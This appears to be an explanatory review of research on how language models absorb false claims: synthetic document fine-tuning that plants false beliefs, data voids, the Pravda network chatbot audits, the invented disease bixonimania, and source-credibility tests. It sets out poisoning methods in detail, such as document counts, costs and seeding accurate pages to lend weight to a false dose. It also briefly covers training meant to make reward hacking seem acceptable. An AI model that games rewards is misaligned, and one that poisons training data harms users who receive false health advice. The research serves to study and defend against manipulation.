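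Some researchers now guard against implicit meta-learning when they use tags. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model on many generated documents that assert chosen facts, with each fact in a tagged part of the prompt. The researchers included some true facts so that the model would not take the tag as a sign of falsehood. This precaution applies the same reasoning, though it does not measure the effect.

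### Agreement with the majority

The experiments so far don't show what makes a source look reliable to a model when nobody has arranged the data to reward accuracy. *Formality is Favored* comes closest to an answer. It fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on conflicting biographies of 1,000 fictional people, with five biographies per person in each of two styles, and then counted how often the model gave a higher probability to the facts from one style than to those from the other.

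The newspaper style won 64% of comparisons with the style of a novel and 61% of those with social media. Correct spelling won 60% of comparisons with poor spelling. Newspapers and scientific reports were about even. Among Pythia models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size, reaching 77% in the version with 6.9 billion parameters.

These preferences for apparent credibility are real but modest. A win rate in comparisons is not a weight in training, but if it were, 64% would correspond to a weight of about 1.8 and 77% to about 3.4. Both are well below the 5.7 that the sound supplement documents need. The next section covers an experiment in which apparent credibility made no difference to what a model came to believe.

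The researchers suspected that models prefer newspapers because text in that style tends to agree with the rest of the corpus. To test this, they invented two groups of newspapers and attributed biographies to them by opening each with "According to" and a newspaper's name. For some people, they added unattributed biographies, nine that agreed with the first group for every one that agreed with the second. For others, the training data contained only one biography from each group, but the model came to favour the first group's version for them too. When the added biographies were evenly split, the model had almost no preference.

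The same method could undo preferences from pretraining. When the added biographies were evenly split between the newspaper and novel versions, the model's preference for newspapers disappeared. When nine out of ten matched the novel version, the model came to prefer novels.

Every person was fictional, so the majority version was no truer than any other. *Formality is Favored* therefore supports the claim that models learn which sources to favour, but it also shows that they can learn this from agreement with other text. Agreement is a reasonable guide on well-covered subjects, where the majority is usually right, but it may not be in a data void. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also warn that widespread conspiracy theories or misunderstandings could support one another and mislead a model about which sources are reliable.

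Krestnikov found a comparable limit in experiments without sources. In models with 418 million to 3.1 billion parameters, correct solutions received 54–57% of the probability when the errors were random. Their share fell to 43–45% when a visible digit in the problem determined which error appeared, making the errors learnable. The correct solution still beat the specific error that the pattern predicted, and the lower share may partly reflect lower confidence in general. Even so, training gave correct solutions no special advantage once the errors became predictable.

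### A track record on other subjects

In the supplement example, the mass-produced pages look like the better source. The dose on each one matches 33 of the other 39 documents (85%), while the dose in a sound document matches only five (13%). A model that judged usefulness only from these 40 documents would learn to favour the mass-produced pages, and it would give the wrong dose even more weight than its share of the documents.

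For the view to favour the right dose, the evidence about the sources has to come from other subjects. Suppose that on well-covered subjects, text resembling the sound documents is right 95% of the time and text resembling the mass-produced pages is right 60% of the time. Suppose also that 0.3 g and 3 g are equally likely beforehand and are the only possible doses. For an ideal reader who treats the documents as independent, a source that is right with probability p multiplies the odds of the dose it gives by p/(1 − p). The odds in favour of the right dose are then

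(0.95/0.05)^6 ÷ (0.60/0.40)^34 ≈ 48 to 1

On a logarithmic scale, each sound document counts for about 7.3 times as much as a mass-produced one, which is above the break-even value of 5.7. But if the mass-produced pages are right 70% of the time on other subjects, this ratio drops to 3.5 and the odds become about 69,000 to 1 against the right dose. The odds turn against the right dose once the mass-produced pages' accuracy on other subjects exceeds about 63%.

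A machine-written herbal could easily meet that standard. Language models have a lot of information about chamomile and ginger, so a book written by one will probably get most of the familiar plants right. That accuracy would then lend weight to the book's claims about a supplement on which the model had little information. Someone who wanted to promote the wrong dose could cheaply publish accurate pages about common remedies first.

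The odds are so extreme because the calculation treats the 34 pages as independent evidence. If the ideal reader realised that they all derived from one source and counted them once, it would strongly favour the right dose even at 70%. To do the same, a model would have to detect the copying across documents that it may see far apart in training. *The SMeL Test* notes that models often don't see several documents together during training, let alone several on the same subject.

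The calculation also assumes that the model can tell the two groups apart. If the 34 pages use the format and vocabulary of a pharmacology handbook, the model may assign them the same 95% record as the sound documents. Each document then has equal weight, and the model favors the more common dose.

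## The view that plausibility and consistency matter more than credentials

Making the 34 pages look like a pharmacology handbook increases their influence on a model only if the model gives weight to how documents look. On another view, appearance matters very little, and a model internalizes a claim when many documents state it plainly and agree with each other, and when it fits what the model already knows. The people and institutions named in the documents hardly matter on this view.

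*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) provides most of the evidence for this view. The researchers planted false claims in language models and measured how deeply the models believed them.

### Planting a false claim

Their main method, synthetic document fine-tuning, further trains a finished model on generated documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. For each claim, the researchers started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true, including background, supporting reasons and consequences. A language model then listed kinds of document that might exist in that world, such as news articles, academic papers and textbooks. It generated ideas for specific documents of each kind, then wrote and revised them.

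This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and cost roughly $80 per claim. The researchers added 40,000 ordinary web pages to make the model less likely to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open, post-trained model from Meta, on the mixture.

They repeated this for 24 false claims in four grades of plausibility. The "egregious" claims contradict basic knowledge, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. The "subtle" ones are technical and sound reasonable until someone checks them, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The other two grades are about recent events, one covering events before the model's original training data ends and the other covering events after.

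### Three tests of belief

A model that has internalized a claim should do more than repeat it, so Slocum and colleagues tested for three properties. The first, which they called generality, is that the model uses the claim in tasks only indirectly related to it. For the cake claim, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run.

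To test robustness, the researchers told the model that its recent training had included something false and asked it to answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the planted claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. To test how the model represented the claim internally, they trained linear probes to separate true statements from false ones and checked whether the probes classified the claim as true or false.

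All but some of the egregious planted claims did well on all three tests. The models used them in related tasks and usually defended them in debate, and the probes classified them as true and the facts they had replaced as false. Models that had only read a false claim in their prompt also used it, but often gave it up when challenged. Longer reasoning made almost no difference. A version of Qwen3-32B trained on the cake claim wrote in its reasoning that 350°F was common advice, but still answered 450°F.

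Training instilled egregious claims less firmly. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The researchers also planted 20 true and 20 false claims in a smaller model and trained probes specifically to find the false ones. The probes detected most of these, but missed every false claim about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. At least this kind of probe, therefore, could not distinguish the most plausible falsehoods from knowledge the model had acquired normally.

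*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* found something similar with a different tool. It trained versions of Qwen3-8B on one false claim each and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in their internal activity. The words appeared when a version processed a false claim it had not been trained on, but not when it processed the one it had been trained on.

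### Where the beliefs are shallow

Other researchers have found planted claims that models repeat but seldom use. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false statements about capital cities, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", using 1,000 statements per country. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of cases.

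The researchers then asked each model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and used a fixed rule to pick the city that best fit the answers. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did after matching training on true statements. The rule tolerates one wrong answer out of seven, which explains some of the gap. Even so, a model trained on the supplement pages might answer "3 g" and still get the number of capsules wrong.

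The claim that Berlin is the capital of France is extremely implausible, and the training statements followed fixed templates. By the standards of Slocum and colleagues, both the implausibility and the repetitive format should make a belief shallow. But the problem also arises with varied documents. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, notes from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes models that recall a planted fact when asked about it but do not act on it in other tasks. Writing the documents to resemble those tasks helped.

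Teaching a model a new attitude may be harder than teaching it a fact. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that described exploiting flaws in its training tasks as compatible with good behaviour. The documents did not protect the model from the broader misbehaviour that learning such exploits can cause.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as belief. *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?* argues that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that are easy to check. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that researchers cannot independently confirm that a false belief was planted, because they must use the same tests they would use to find out what any model believes.

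### Changing the names on the documents

In the experiment most relevant to low-quality sources, Slocum and colleagues varied how credible the documents looked while keeping their claims the same. They had a language model rewrite the finished documents with as few other changes as possible. One version named well-known, credible people and institutions, another named believable invented ones, and a third removed all affiliations and other marks of credibility. These changes made no clear difference to how strongly the model believed the claim.

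Another version replaced technical language with everyday language, and this did lower belief on some measures. The largest drop came in a test where the model reads full descriptions of the true and false worlds and chooses the more likely one. Those descriptions are highly technical, so they may have been less familiar to a model trained on plain language. The rewriting also made many documents more generic. Technical language may therefore make a model somewhat more likely to believe a false claim, but the experiment does not establish that it does so by making the source look more authoritative.

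Training on 40,000 documents might plant a claim so firmly that changing the name could show no effect. The drop with plain language is evidence against this, since at least some of the scores had room to fall. Still, a better test would use a few thousand documents, where belief is only starting to form.

### What did strengthen belief

Slocum and colleagues started with poor documents that were vague about the claim, contradicted the description of the false world, and contained leftover placeholders such as "[Name Here]". They then revised the documents to fix different faults. Removing contradictions so that the documents agreed with each other, or stating the claim more directly, raised belief substantially, while making the documents look more realistic did much less.

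Obvious signs of machine writing would therefore do little to protect a model from the supplement pages. Careless errors might protect it more, because a model would learn a recipe poorly from a herbal whose recipe uses different ingredients from the ones it lists, like the bestseller described earlier.

Krestnikov's small models also show why agreement matters. When each correct solution appeared alongside four different random errors, the models gave it 36% of the probability, compared with the 20% expected from frequency alone. Consistent errors had no such disadvantage, even in Wikipedia paragraphs where one name always replaced another, such as "Japan" for every "France". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text preferred the original in only 46% to 49% of comparisons.

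The 34 supplement pages have such a large effect because they all give the same wrong dose, 3 g. If they were spread evenly over 17 different wrong doses, with two pages for each, the right dose would still appear on only six of the 40 pages, but it would be the most common answer, and an assistant that always chose its most probable answer would give it.

Models were much better at applying a claim to related subjects when the documents containing it were more varied. Slocum and colleagues found this by keeping the number of documents at 40,000 and changing how many different instructions they used to generate them. Answers to direct questions hardly changed. A supplement dose that appears in recipes, shopping guides and patient stories should therefore affect a model's answers on more related subjects than one that appears in 34 rewordings of the same product description.

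They also compared training sets of 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly one to five million tokens, but egregious claims needed more. For plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as using new ones. For one egregious claim, repeating 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones cut belief from 80% to 50%.

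Amounts below that range can also have an effect. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu used Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, which claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. After a model was trained on data that included just 100 passages from the posts, about 4,500 tokens in all, 15 of its 36 answers about the fires stated the arson arrests as fact. The count ranged from two to eight answers out of 12 across three training runs, but neither control condition produced more than one such answer in any run.

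Models also retained the false story better than the false number. They often lost the figure of 183 but still described arson arrests, and misleading wording about arrests had this effect even when the posts gave the correct figure of 24. For the supplement, a model might lose "3 g" but retain the claim that people should take a lot of it.

### Plausibility before training

How plausible the model already found a claim was a good predictor of whether it would later believe it. Before training, Slocum and colleagues gave the model multiple-choice questions with a true and a false answer and recorded the probability it assigned to each. Across the 24 claims, the probability of the false answer explained about 60% of the variation in later belief on most measures (r² near 0.6). The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 were a much weaker predictor.

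*What happens when you train models on false facts* seems to contradict this. It reports on models with three and eight billion parameters trained on three false claims. The models' beliefs about related statements changed most when they had started out very sure about those statements. But a belief can change a lot and still end up weak. In the larger model, the probe's estimate for the cake claim rose from 0.09 to 0.47. The estimate for a claim about a newly discovered dwarf planet rose less, from 0.85 to 0.94, but ended up twice as high.

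### Documents labelled false

If models learned how much to trust each document, an explicit warning should stop them from believing it. Slocum and colleagues began every document with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, they also summarized exactly which parts were false. Both warnings weakened the models' belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on their belief in the other claims.

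When the researchers showed the models the documents and asked whether the contents were trustworthy, the models easily spotted the disclaimer and recognised that the contents were false. The original Llama model also rated most of the unlabelled documents as highly artificial, yet it came to believe their claims when trained on them. Models seem to make little use during training of whatever ability they have to judge documents in a prompt.

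One kind of label that did work was an instruction, at the start of each training conversation, to pretend that certain false facts were true. When the researchers removed the instruction, the model no longer asserted those facts. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers, which fits the idea that models keep separate personas. Putting a similar instruction at the top of ordinary documents reduced the model's belief in the false facts but did not reliably prevent it.

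A small 2026 experiment by the LessWrong user gabeorosan initially suggested that more natural labels might also work. Stating plainly that the document was false had little effect, but attributing it to a known fiction author or quoting an expert who denied the claim lowered the model's belief in the claim. After a reader criticized the experiment for testing only one claim, gabeorosan agreed that the result was largely due to differences in phrasing and to the model learning to disbelieve that particular fact.

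Rewriting a claim is more effective than labelling it at stopping a model from learning it. When Tian and Rizoiu trained on corrected versions of the bushfire posts, the model asserted arson arrests in three of 36 answers, close to the one in 36 after training on neutral text. A supplement shop's small print saying that no regulator has checked its claims would therefore probably do little to stop a model from learning the dose, but changing the dose on the page from 3 g to 0.3 g would do far more.

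### How fine-tuning differs from pretraining

Synthetic document fine-tuning is an unusual way for a model to learn a fact. Half the documents in the training mix assert one claim, whereas the 40 supplement documents are a tiny part of a pretraining corpus. The model also sees the synthetic documents last, after it has learned nearly everything else, and none of them contradicts the claim, so the only conflicting information is what the model already knows. The range of 2,000 to 10,000 documents therefore doesn't estimate how many web pages it would take to plant a claim during pretraining.

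This kind of training also has side effects. Slocum and colleagues found that, without precautions, a model's internal activity contained traces of the planted claim even when it processed unrelated web pages. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that measures to reduce such traces also affect how strongly the model believes the claim. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, models trained on one false claim became worse at telling real things from invented ones. Some of the credulity in these experiments may therefore come from the training method, and a model that saw the same documents during pretraining might be less likely to believe them.

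### Why both sets of experiments can be right

In the previous section's tag experiments, a source's record affected how much a model learned from it, while changing the names in Slocum and colleagues' generated documents had no effect. An important difference is that only the tag experiments gave the model evidence of each source's accuracy. Nothing in the generated documents showed that those naming a famous university were right more often than those naming nobody. A famous name could help only through what the model had learned about it in pretraining, and unreliable text cites famous institutions too.

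The same explanation applies to the warnings. Nothing in the training data contradicted the documents that carried a warning, so the model had no examples to teach it to discount those documents.

Another difference is whether claims compete. In *Formality is Favored*, the biographies contradicted each other, and the modest preference for formal styles varied with the kind of fact. Newspapers beat social media in 78% of comparisons about birth dates, but only 53% of those about employers. A preference this small could decide between closely matched claims but have no visible effect when every document supports the same claim.

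These explanations are plausible but untested. A direct test would train a model on two contradictory sets of documents, attribute only one set to famous names, and vary the size of each set. Without such a test, the results support a limited version of this view, in which credentials alone do little to make a model accept a claim that no other document disputes. Credentials may still matter when sources disagree, as they do about the supplement.

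### Why an obscure dose has little protection

The view suggests that a model's existing knowledge is its best defence against a false claim. A simple way to include that knowledge in the supplement example is to multiply the odds from counting documents by the odds the model would give before reading any of them:

odds of the wrong dose = (34/6) × (prior odds of the wrong dose)

If the pages recommended 300 g a day, a model would have good reason to doubt them, since that is more than half a pound of powder. With prior odds of 1,000 to 1 against it, the wrong dose would end up with a probability of only about 0.6%, even though more documents recommend it than the correct one.

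But general knowledge about supplements gives a model little reason to prefer 300 mg or 3 g, since many herbal extracts come in 300 mg capsules and people commonly take 3 to 5 g of creatine a day. With even prior odds, the wrong dose gets 85%, the same as from counting alone. A pharmacologist would find a tenfold error egregious, but for a model that knows nothing else about the supplement, it is closer to a false report of a minor recent event. Models accepted false reports of that kind most readily, and they were the hardest to detect with probes.

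Information about related subjects could change this. Suppose the model had learned from well-covered chemistry that the supplement's active compound is toxic above 1 g, and that this made 0.3 g ten times as likely as 3 g before training on any of the 40 documents. The wrong dose, 3 g, would then get 36%, making the right dose more likely. However, the formula assumes that the model connects the two subjects, and the experiments on planted claims show that models often fail to apply facts they can recite.

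## The view that the cause is a shortage of good text

The fourth view is that the main problem is a shortage of good text. Hardly anyone has written about the supplement, for example, so a model's training data contains little that contradicts the 3 g dose. On this view, models repeat fringe claims on subjects where nothing better exists, and they would do so even if nobody had tried to flood the web with those claims.

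This view uses the same arithmetic as the view that repetition decides. With s sound documents and m mass-produced ones, the wrong dose's share of the documents is m/(s + m). The two views differ on whether s or m usually explains a wrong answer. If nobody had written the six sound documents, the wrong dose would have a 100% share whether one page gave it or 34 did, so the extra pages would add nothing. If there were 600 sound documents, the same 34 pages would have a share of only 5%.

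A shortage of good text can also cause errors without any bad source. Kandpal and colleagues found that models got most questions wrong when the training corpus had only about ten relevant documents, and many of those answers were presumably guesses. But a guess will rarely match a particular fringe claim, so for a model to repeat one, the corpus must still contain some bad pages that make the claim, though not many.

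### Five kinds of data void

The idea of a data void comes from research on search engines. In 2018, Golebiewski and boyd listed three kinds, one of which involved no manipulation. Their example of that kind was an image search for "CEO", which returned dozens of pictures of white men, partly because stock-photo companies labeled few other pictures "CEO". In 2019 they replaced the list with five kinds.

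The first is breaking news, when a place that few people had searched for, such as Sutherland Springs, suddenly attracts many searches before reporters have published much about it. According to Data & Society's *The Fragmentation of Truth*, Google then draws on newer material from Twitter and Reddit, which gives an advantage to whoever posts there first.

Strategic new terms are phrases that manipulators invent, surround with their own content, and then push into wider use. One example is "crisis actors", a label that online conspiracy theorists made up for survivors and parents after the Sandy Hook school shooting in 2012. The label reached national news six years later, after another shooting, according to the Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe's summary of the report. After CNN interviewed a student so that he could deny the theory, more people searched for the phrase and found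 conspiracy material that had been building up for years, according to the report as quoted in Nieman Lab's *Watch your language* (2019).

An outdated term creates a void when writers stop using it before searchers do. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) repeats the report's example of "social justice". Activists and institutions once wrote most of the content around this phrase, but writers who mock "social justice warriors" later took over the term.

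Fragmented concepts occur when different words for one subject lead to separate sets of pages. In the summer of 2018, searches for "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" returned different results, each with its own political slant. The last kind, problematic queries, are disturbing or loaded questions that good sources don't address in the same words. For example, a search for "did the Holocaust happen?" brought up pages by Holocaust deniers.

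These kinds of data void probably don't all matter equally in pretraining. The Assembly Fellowship (2020) tracked data voids over time and found that news coverage quickly fills those around breaking news, while more obscure ones persist and slowly collect bad content. A corpus assembled a year after a shooting should therefore contain plenty of proper reporting on it. Outdated terms are a problem in search because search engines favour fresh pages, but pretraining has no such general preference, and web archives still contain the older pages.

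New terms, and concepts that are discussed in different wordings, are more likely to cause problems. If only promoters use a phrase, all the text a model sees about it comes from them. The supplement would be an example if its sellers had made up its name. The training loss applies to each context separately, so a model can also learn a mainstream answer to one wording of a question and a fringe answer to another.

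### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known argument about data voids and chatbots concerns the Pravda network, a large group of websites linked to the Kremlin. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. It suggested that the network was practicing "LLM grooming", which means publishing false claims in the hope that they end up in training data or in the search results chatbots use.

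Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much smaller problem. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 English prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They ran each prompt on each chatbot four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) referred to a Pravda site.

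The difference in prompts explains part of the gap. Alyukov and colleagues took five prompts from NewsGuard and wrote eight more, three about widely debunked claims and five that closely matched very specific Pravda stories. They say NewsGuard relied on obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, so their own set was probably easier. But even if all 21 false answers had come from the five NewsGuard prompts, the rate for those prompts would have been 21 out of 160, or 13%.

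Scoring may explain more of NewsGuard's 33% figure. Alyukov and colleagues say the figure combines answers that repeated a false claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. In their own data, only four of the 34 answers that referred to Pravda used the link to support a false claim. However, NewsGuard did not publish its full prompts or scoring rules, so outsiders can't calculate how much of the 33% this accounts for.

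The choice of chatbots also matters, and an audit of a different set could easily get a figure several times higher or lower. Gemini supported a false claim in 13.5% of its answers in both cities, which accounts for 14 of the 21 false answers. The rate for the other three chatbots together was about 2%. Nearly all the references to Pravda came from Copilot.

The 416 answers also come from only 13 prompts. Except for Gemini, repeated runs of the same chatbot disagreed just 3–4% of the time about whether to support a claim, so the repeats added little information. The 5% figure is good evidence about these prompts, but it only weakly supports conclusions about Russian disinformation in general.

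Alyukov and colleagues attribute the references to data voids because of which prompts produced them. Fourteen appeared in answers to NewsGuard's prompts and 20 in answers to the researchers' own very specific prompts, such as questions about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. The prompts about widely debunked claims produced none. The researchers argue that successful grooming would have led to references across all types of prompt.

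This argument is weaker than it looks, because a flood of pages would also have the most effect on subjects with little competing text, so both explanations predict more references there. The researchers also wrote five of the prompts to match Pravda stories, and searching for a story's details tends to find that story. Separating the explanations would require comparing equally obscure subjects on which the network had published very different numbers of pages. Alyukov and colleagues note that people can create data voids deliberately, in which case the two explanations overlap.

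### Russian sources on well-covered subjects

A third audit, by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, used broader questions and more languages. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek on five subjects related to the war in Ukraine. Each subject had a neutral question, a biased one, and a "malicious" one that demanded material to support a fixed opinion. The questions were also translated into Spanish, French, German and Italian, for a total of 300 answers.

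About 18% of the answers cited a source that the institute attributes to the Russian state. This is more than double the 8% that Alyukov and colleagues found, but the institute's category is much wider and includes RT, Sputnik and sites tied to Russian intelligence. Only two links in the audit led to the Pravda network. The audit counted citations and didn't score whether the answers were true, so its 18% can't be compared with NewsGuard's 33%.

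The results only partly fit the shortage view. The war in Ukraine is one of the most heavily reported subjects of recent years, yet 11% of answers to neutral questions cited Russian state sources, rising to 18% for biased questions and 24% for malicious ones. One malicious prompt asked for sources about Ukrainian refugees plotting terrorist attacks in Europe. Reliable outlets may have published little on that premise, so there can be a void around a particular question even when the wider subject has plenty of good coverage. Maristany de las Casas suggests that voids could also explain differences between subjects, but the audit did not measure how much good text each subject had.

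Language made little difference. Russian state sources appeared in 12 of 60 answers each in Spanish and Italian, and in 9 of 60 each in French and German. But all five languages in the audit have plenty of text online, so the result is weak evidence about languages with little, such as Uyghur or Greenlandic. Golebiewski and boyd expected data voids to be a greater concern outside English, where there is less material to fill them.

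### When one page is enough

Guerra and colleagues tested whether exploiting a shortage of good text takes many pages. They published a single page for each of 56 such topics, then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The page appeared in 31% of the answers, nearly always with a link. When a chatbot cited the page or used its content, it gave a warning only 26.8% of the time. Neither a sceptical tone in the question nor the choice of chatbot made a large difference.

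This result is the strongest evidence for the shortage view, at least for chatbots that search the web, because a single page's influence cannot come from repetition. It also weakens the case that the Pravda network appears in answers about obscure subjects because of its size, although its size could still matter elsewhere.

### Bixonimania

An invented eye disease shows the same thing in medicine. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show students how web text ends up in chatbots' answers. In early 2024 her team made up "bixonimania", a condition that supposedly came from too much screen time and caused sore eyes and discoloured eyelids. They described it in two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online without peer review).

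The preprints contained many clues that they were fake. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and at least one of the papers included an explicit statement that it was made up. The acknowledgements included thanks to colleagues at the Starship Enterprise.

In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot nevertheless called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini told users that blue light caused it. According to Smithsonian magazine, some of the answers were given to people who had asked only about discoloured eyelids and blue light, without mentioning the disease.

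Chatbots were much less likely to bring up the invented disease bixonimania when good text was available. There was no good text about bixonimania itself, but there was plenty about other causes of red eyelids. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains that when she described only the symptoms, chatbots first suggested well-known conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens.

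It also fooled some researchers. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, studied 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes and cited one of the preprints. The journal, *Cureus*, retracted the paper in March 2026. The notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), says the reason was three irrelevant references, including one to "a fictitious disease", and that the authors disagreed with the decision.

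Osmanovic Thunström believes that the citation made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real because it came from a peer-reviewed journal. She had also given the lead author a made-up university because she expected language models to rank universities highly. She described no test of either idea in her account to Scientific American. A fair test would need a second invented disease that appeared only in anonymous posts. With so little other text about the disease, such posts might have worked just as well.

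### What these results say about pretraining

All of these cases involve chatbots that could search the web, so they are mainly evidence about retrieval. Osmanovic Thunström traces the answers about bixonimania to Common Crawl, but this is unlikely for the earliest answers, because chatbots were describing the disease within weeks or months of the first blog post. Training Olmo 3 took about eight weeks, and developers also need time to collect data beforehand and test the model afterwards. Later models may well have learned about bixonimania in training, but showing this would require asking them about it with search turned off.

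The same problem affects the Pravda audits. An answer with a working link to a recent article almost certainly used a search. In 17 answers, though, chatbots supported a false claim without using a Pravda link to do so. These claims could have come from the weights, from other web pages, or from the chatbot accepting the premise of the question. Maristany de las Casas concludes that outsiders have too little access to data to tell whether grooming is happening on a large scale.

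Pretraining may also behave differently from search, because a search engine can find a single page, while a model often fails to learn a fact even from ten. One page about the supplement would probably not be enough for a pretrained model to learn the dose, but a chatbot with search might repeat it word for word. Someone trying to exploit a void in pretraining would need at least some repetition, which makes this view harder to separate from the first.

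Waight and colleagues found a link between low press freedom and answers that favour the government. This is the best evidence on shortages in pretraining, since critical text is likely to be scarce where the press is not free. But their main case was Chinese, which has an enormous amount of text online, so a shortage of good text has to mean a shortage on a particular subject, such as the Communist Party's record, and not just a small amount of text in the language.

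### Publishing good text

If a shortage is the cause, the obvious remedy is to write what is missing. Golebiewski and boyd argue that removing bad pages doesn't work by itself, because new ones can easily replace them. They want search engines and publishers to work together to find and fill risky voids. Alyukov and colleagues similarly suggest that search companies work with news organisations to cover neglected subjects in advance.

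One good page can be enough to top search results. Nieman Lab recalls a 2004 contest to get a web page to the top of Google's results for "nigritude ultramarine", a phrase that had not existed online before. Search-ranking specialists tried many tricks, but the blogger Anil Dash won with a single post that readers linked to. The post was still the top result 15 years later.

Pretraining gives no such advantage for ranking first. If models weighted all documents equally, the supplement would need 28 more sound documents for the right dose to draw level with the wrong one, and a total of 300 more for it to reach 90%. The new documents would have to differ enough in wording to survive deduplication. If models gave each sound document ten times the weight of a mass-produced one, 25 more would be enough to reach 90%. How well this remedy works therefore depends partly on whether models learn to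 give reliable sources more weight.

When others publish good pages, the people producing bad ones can respond. Golebiewski and boyd point out that manipulators have more incentive to write such content than their opponents have to counter it. Manipulators can also move to another search phrase that has few good pages. Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015, wrote that a search for "black on white crime" had led him to a white supremacist site. News coverage after the murders gave search engines better pages to show for that phrase, but white nationalists switched to a different one.

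Golebiewski and boyd think search engines can deal with voids around problematic queries and outdated terms much more easily than those around new terms or breaking news. Nobody can write a correction for a fake disease before it is invented, so the better protection in such cases is good text on related subjects. For example, information about conjunctivitis kept bixonimania out of chatbots' first suggestions. Once the hoax became widely known, several chatbots began answering questions about it correctly, though their developers may also have intervened.

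How the new text is written matters too. Even videos that debunked the "crisis actors" theory helped spread it, so a page that just gives the dose as 0.3 g may be safer than one that repeats "3 g" to reject it.

Where nobody has written anything good on a topic, adding a warning is easier than producing good text. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (Robertson, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes the banners that Google already shows for some data voids. Alyukov and colleagues say that Google shows them inconsistently, and propose passing them on to chatbots that use the search results. This could help with retrieval, but it would not change what a model has already learned.

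Kandpal and colleagues ran the closest pretraining test of this remedy, but in reverse. They deleted relevant documents, which lowered the model's accuracy. This suggests that adding good text would help if there is enough of it and crawlers can collect it. A medical publisher that blocks crawlers could fill the gap on the web without filling it in the corpus.

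## Credentials against repetition when the documents are in the prompt

Even if good pages about the supplement exist, a chatbot with search will probably find bad ones too and have to choose between them. Researchers can study this choice much more easily than pretraining, because they can write the conflicting documents themselves, put them in a prompt, and change only the source's name or the number of copies. This is also the only setting in which they have tested credentials directly against repetition.

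### Invented facts from invented sources

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The questions were about fictional people, organisations and products, so the models could not know the answers from training. Each prompt contained two tables about the same subject that differed in one value, such as a date of birth, and the model chose between the two values by answering A or B. Using tables kept differences in writing style from affecting the choice.

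Above each table the researchers named an invented source, which was a government agency, a newspaper, a person or a social media account. Many models lean towards the first or the second table whatever it contains, so every pair appeared in both orders. The measure of source preference compares a model's answers with and without the names:

preference for source x over source y = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

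Here x is the source of the table that supports answer A, and y is the source of the other table. Suppose the first table gives a supplement's dose as 0.3 g and the second gives it as 3 g. When neither table has a source, a model gives 0.3 g a probability of 50%. If that rises to 65% when the source is a health agency for the first table and a social media account for the second, the model's preference for the agency is 15 percentage points.

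All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one headed "No source available". Government agencies ranked first overall, newspapers second and individuals last, and 11 of the 13 models placed both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Models also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation. That preference disappeared when the researchers presented similar figures as article IDs, so large numbers alone don't explain it. Academic titles had only a weak effect.

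None of the agencies existed, so an official-sounding name was enough to gain an advantage, and the owners of the 34 supplement pages could easily invent one.

### Two sources or two copies

Schuster and colleagues then tested three ways of giving the social media claim extra support against a single government table. They measured how far each one moved the source preference from its original value.

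| Support for the social media claim | Extra source? | Extra copy of the text? | Average shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two accounts, each heading its own table | Yes | Yes | 33.90 |
| Two accounts heading one table | Yes | No | 6.17 |
| One account, with its table shown twice | No | Yes | 30.04 |

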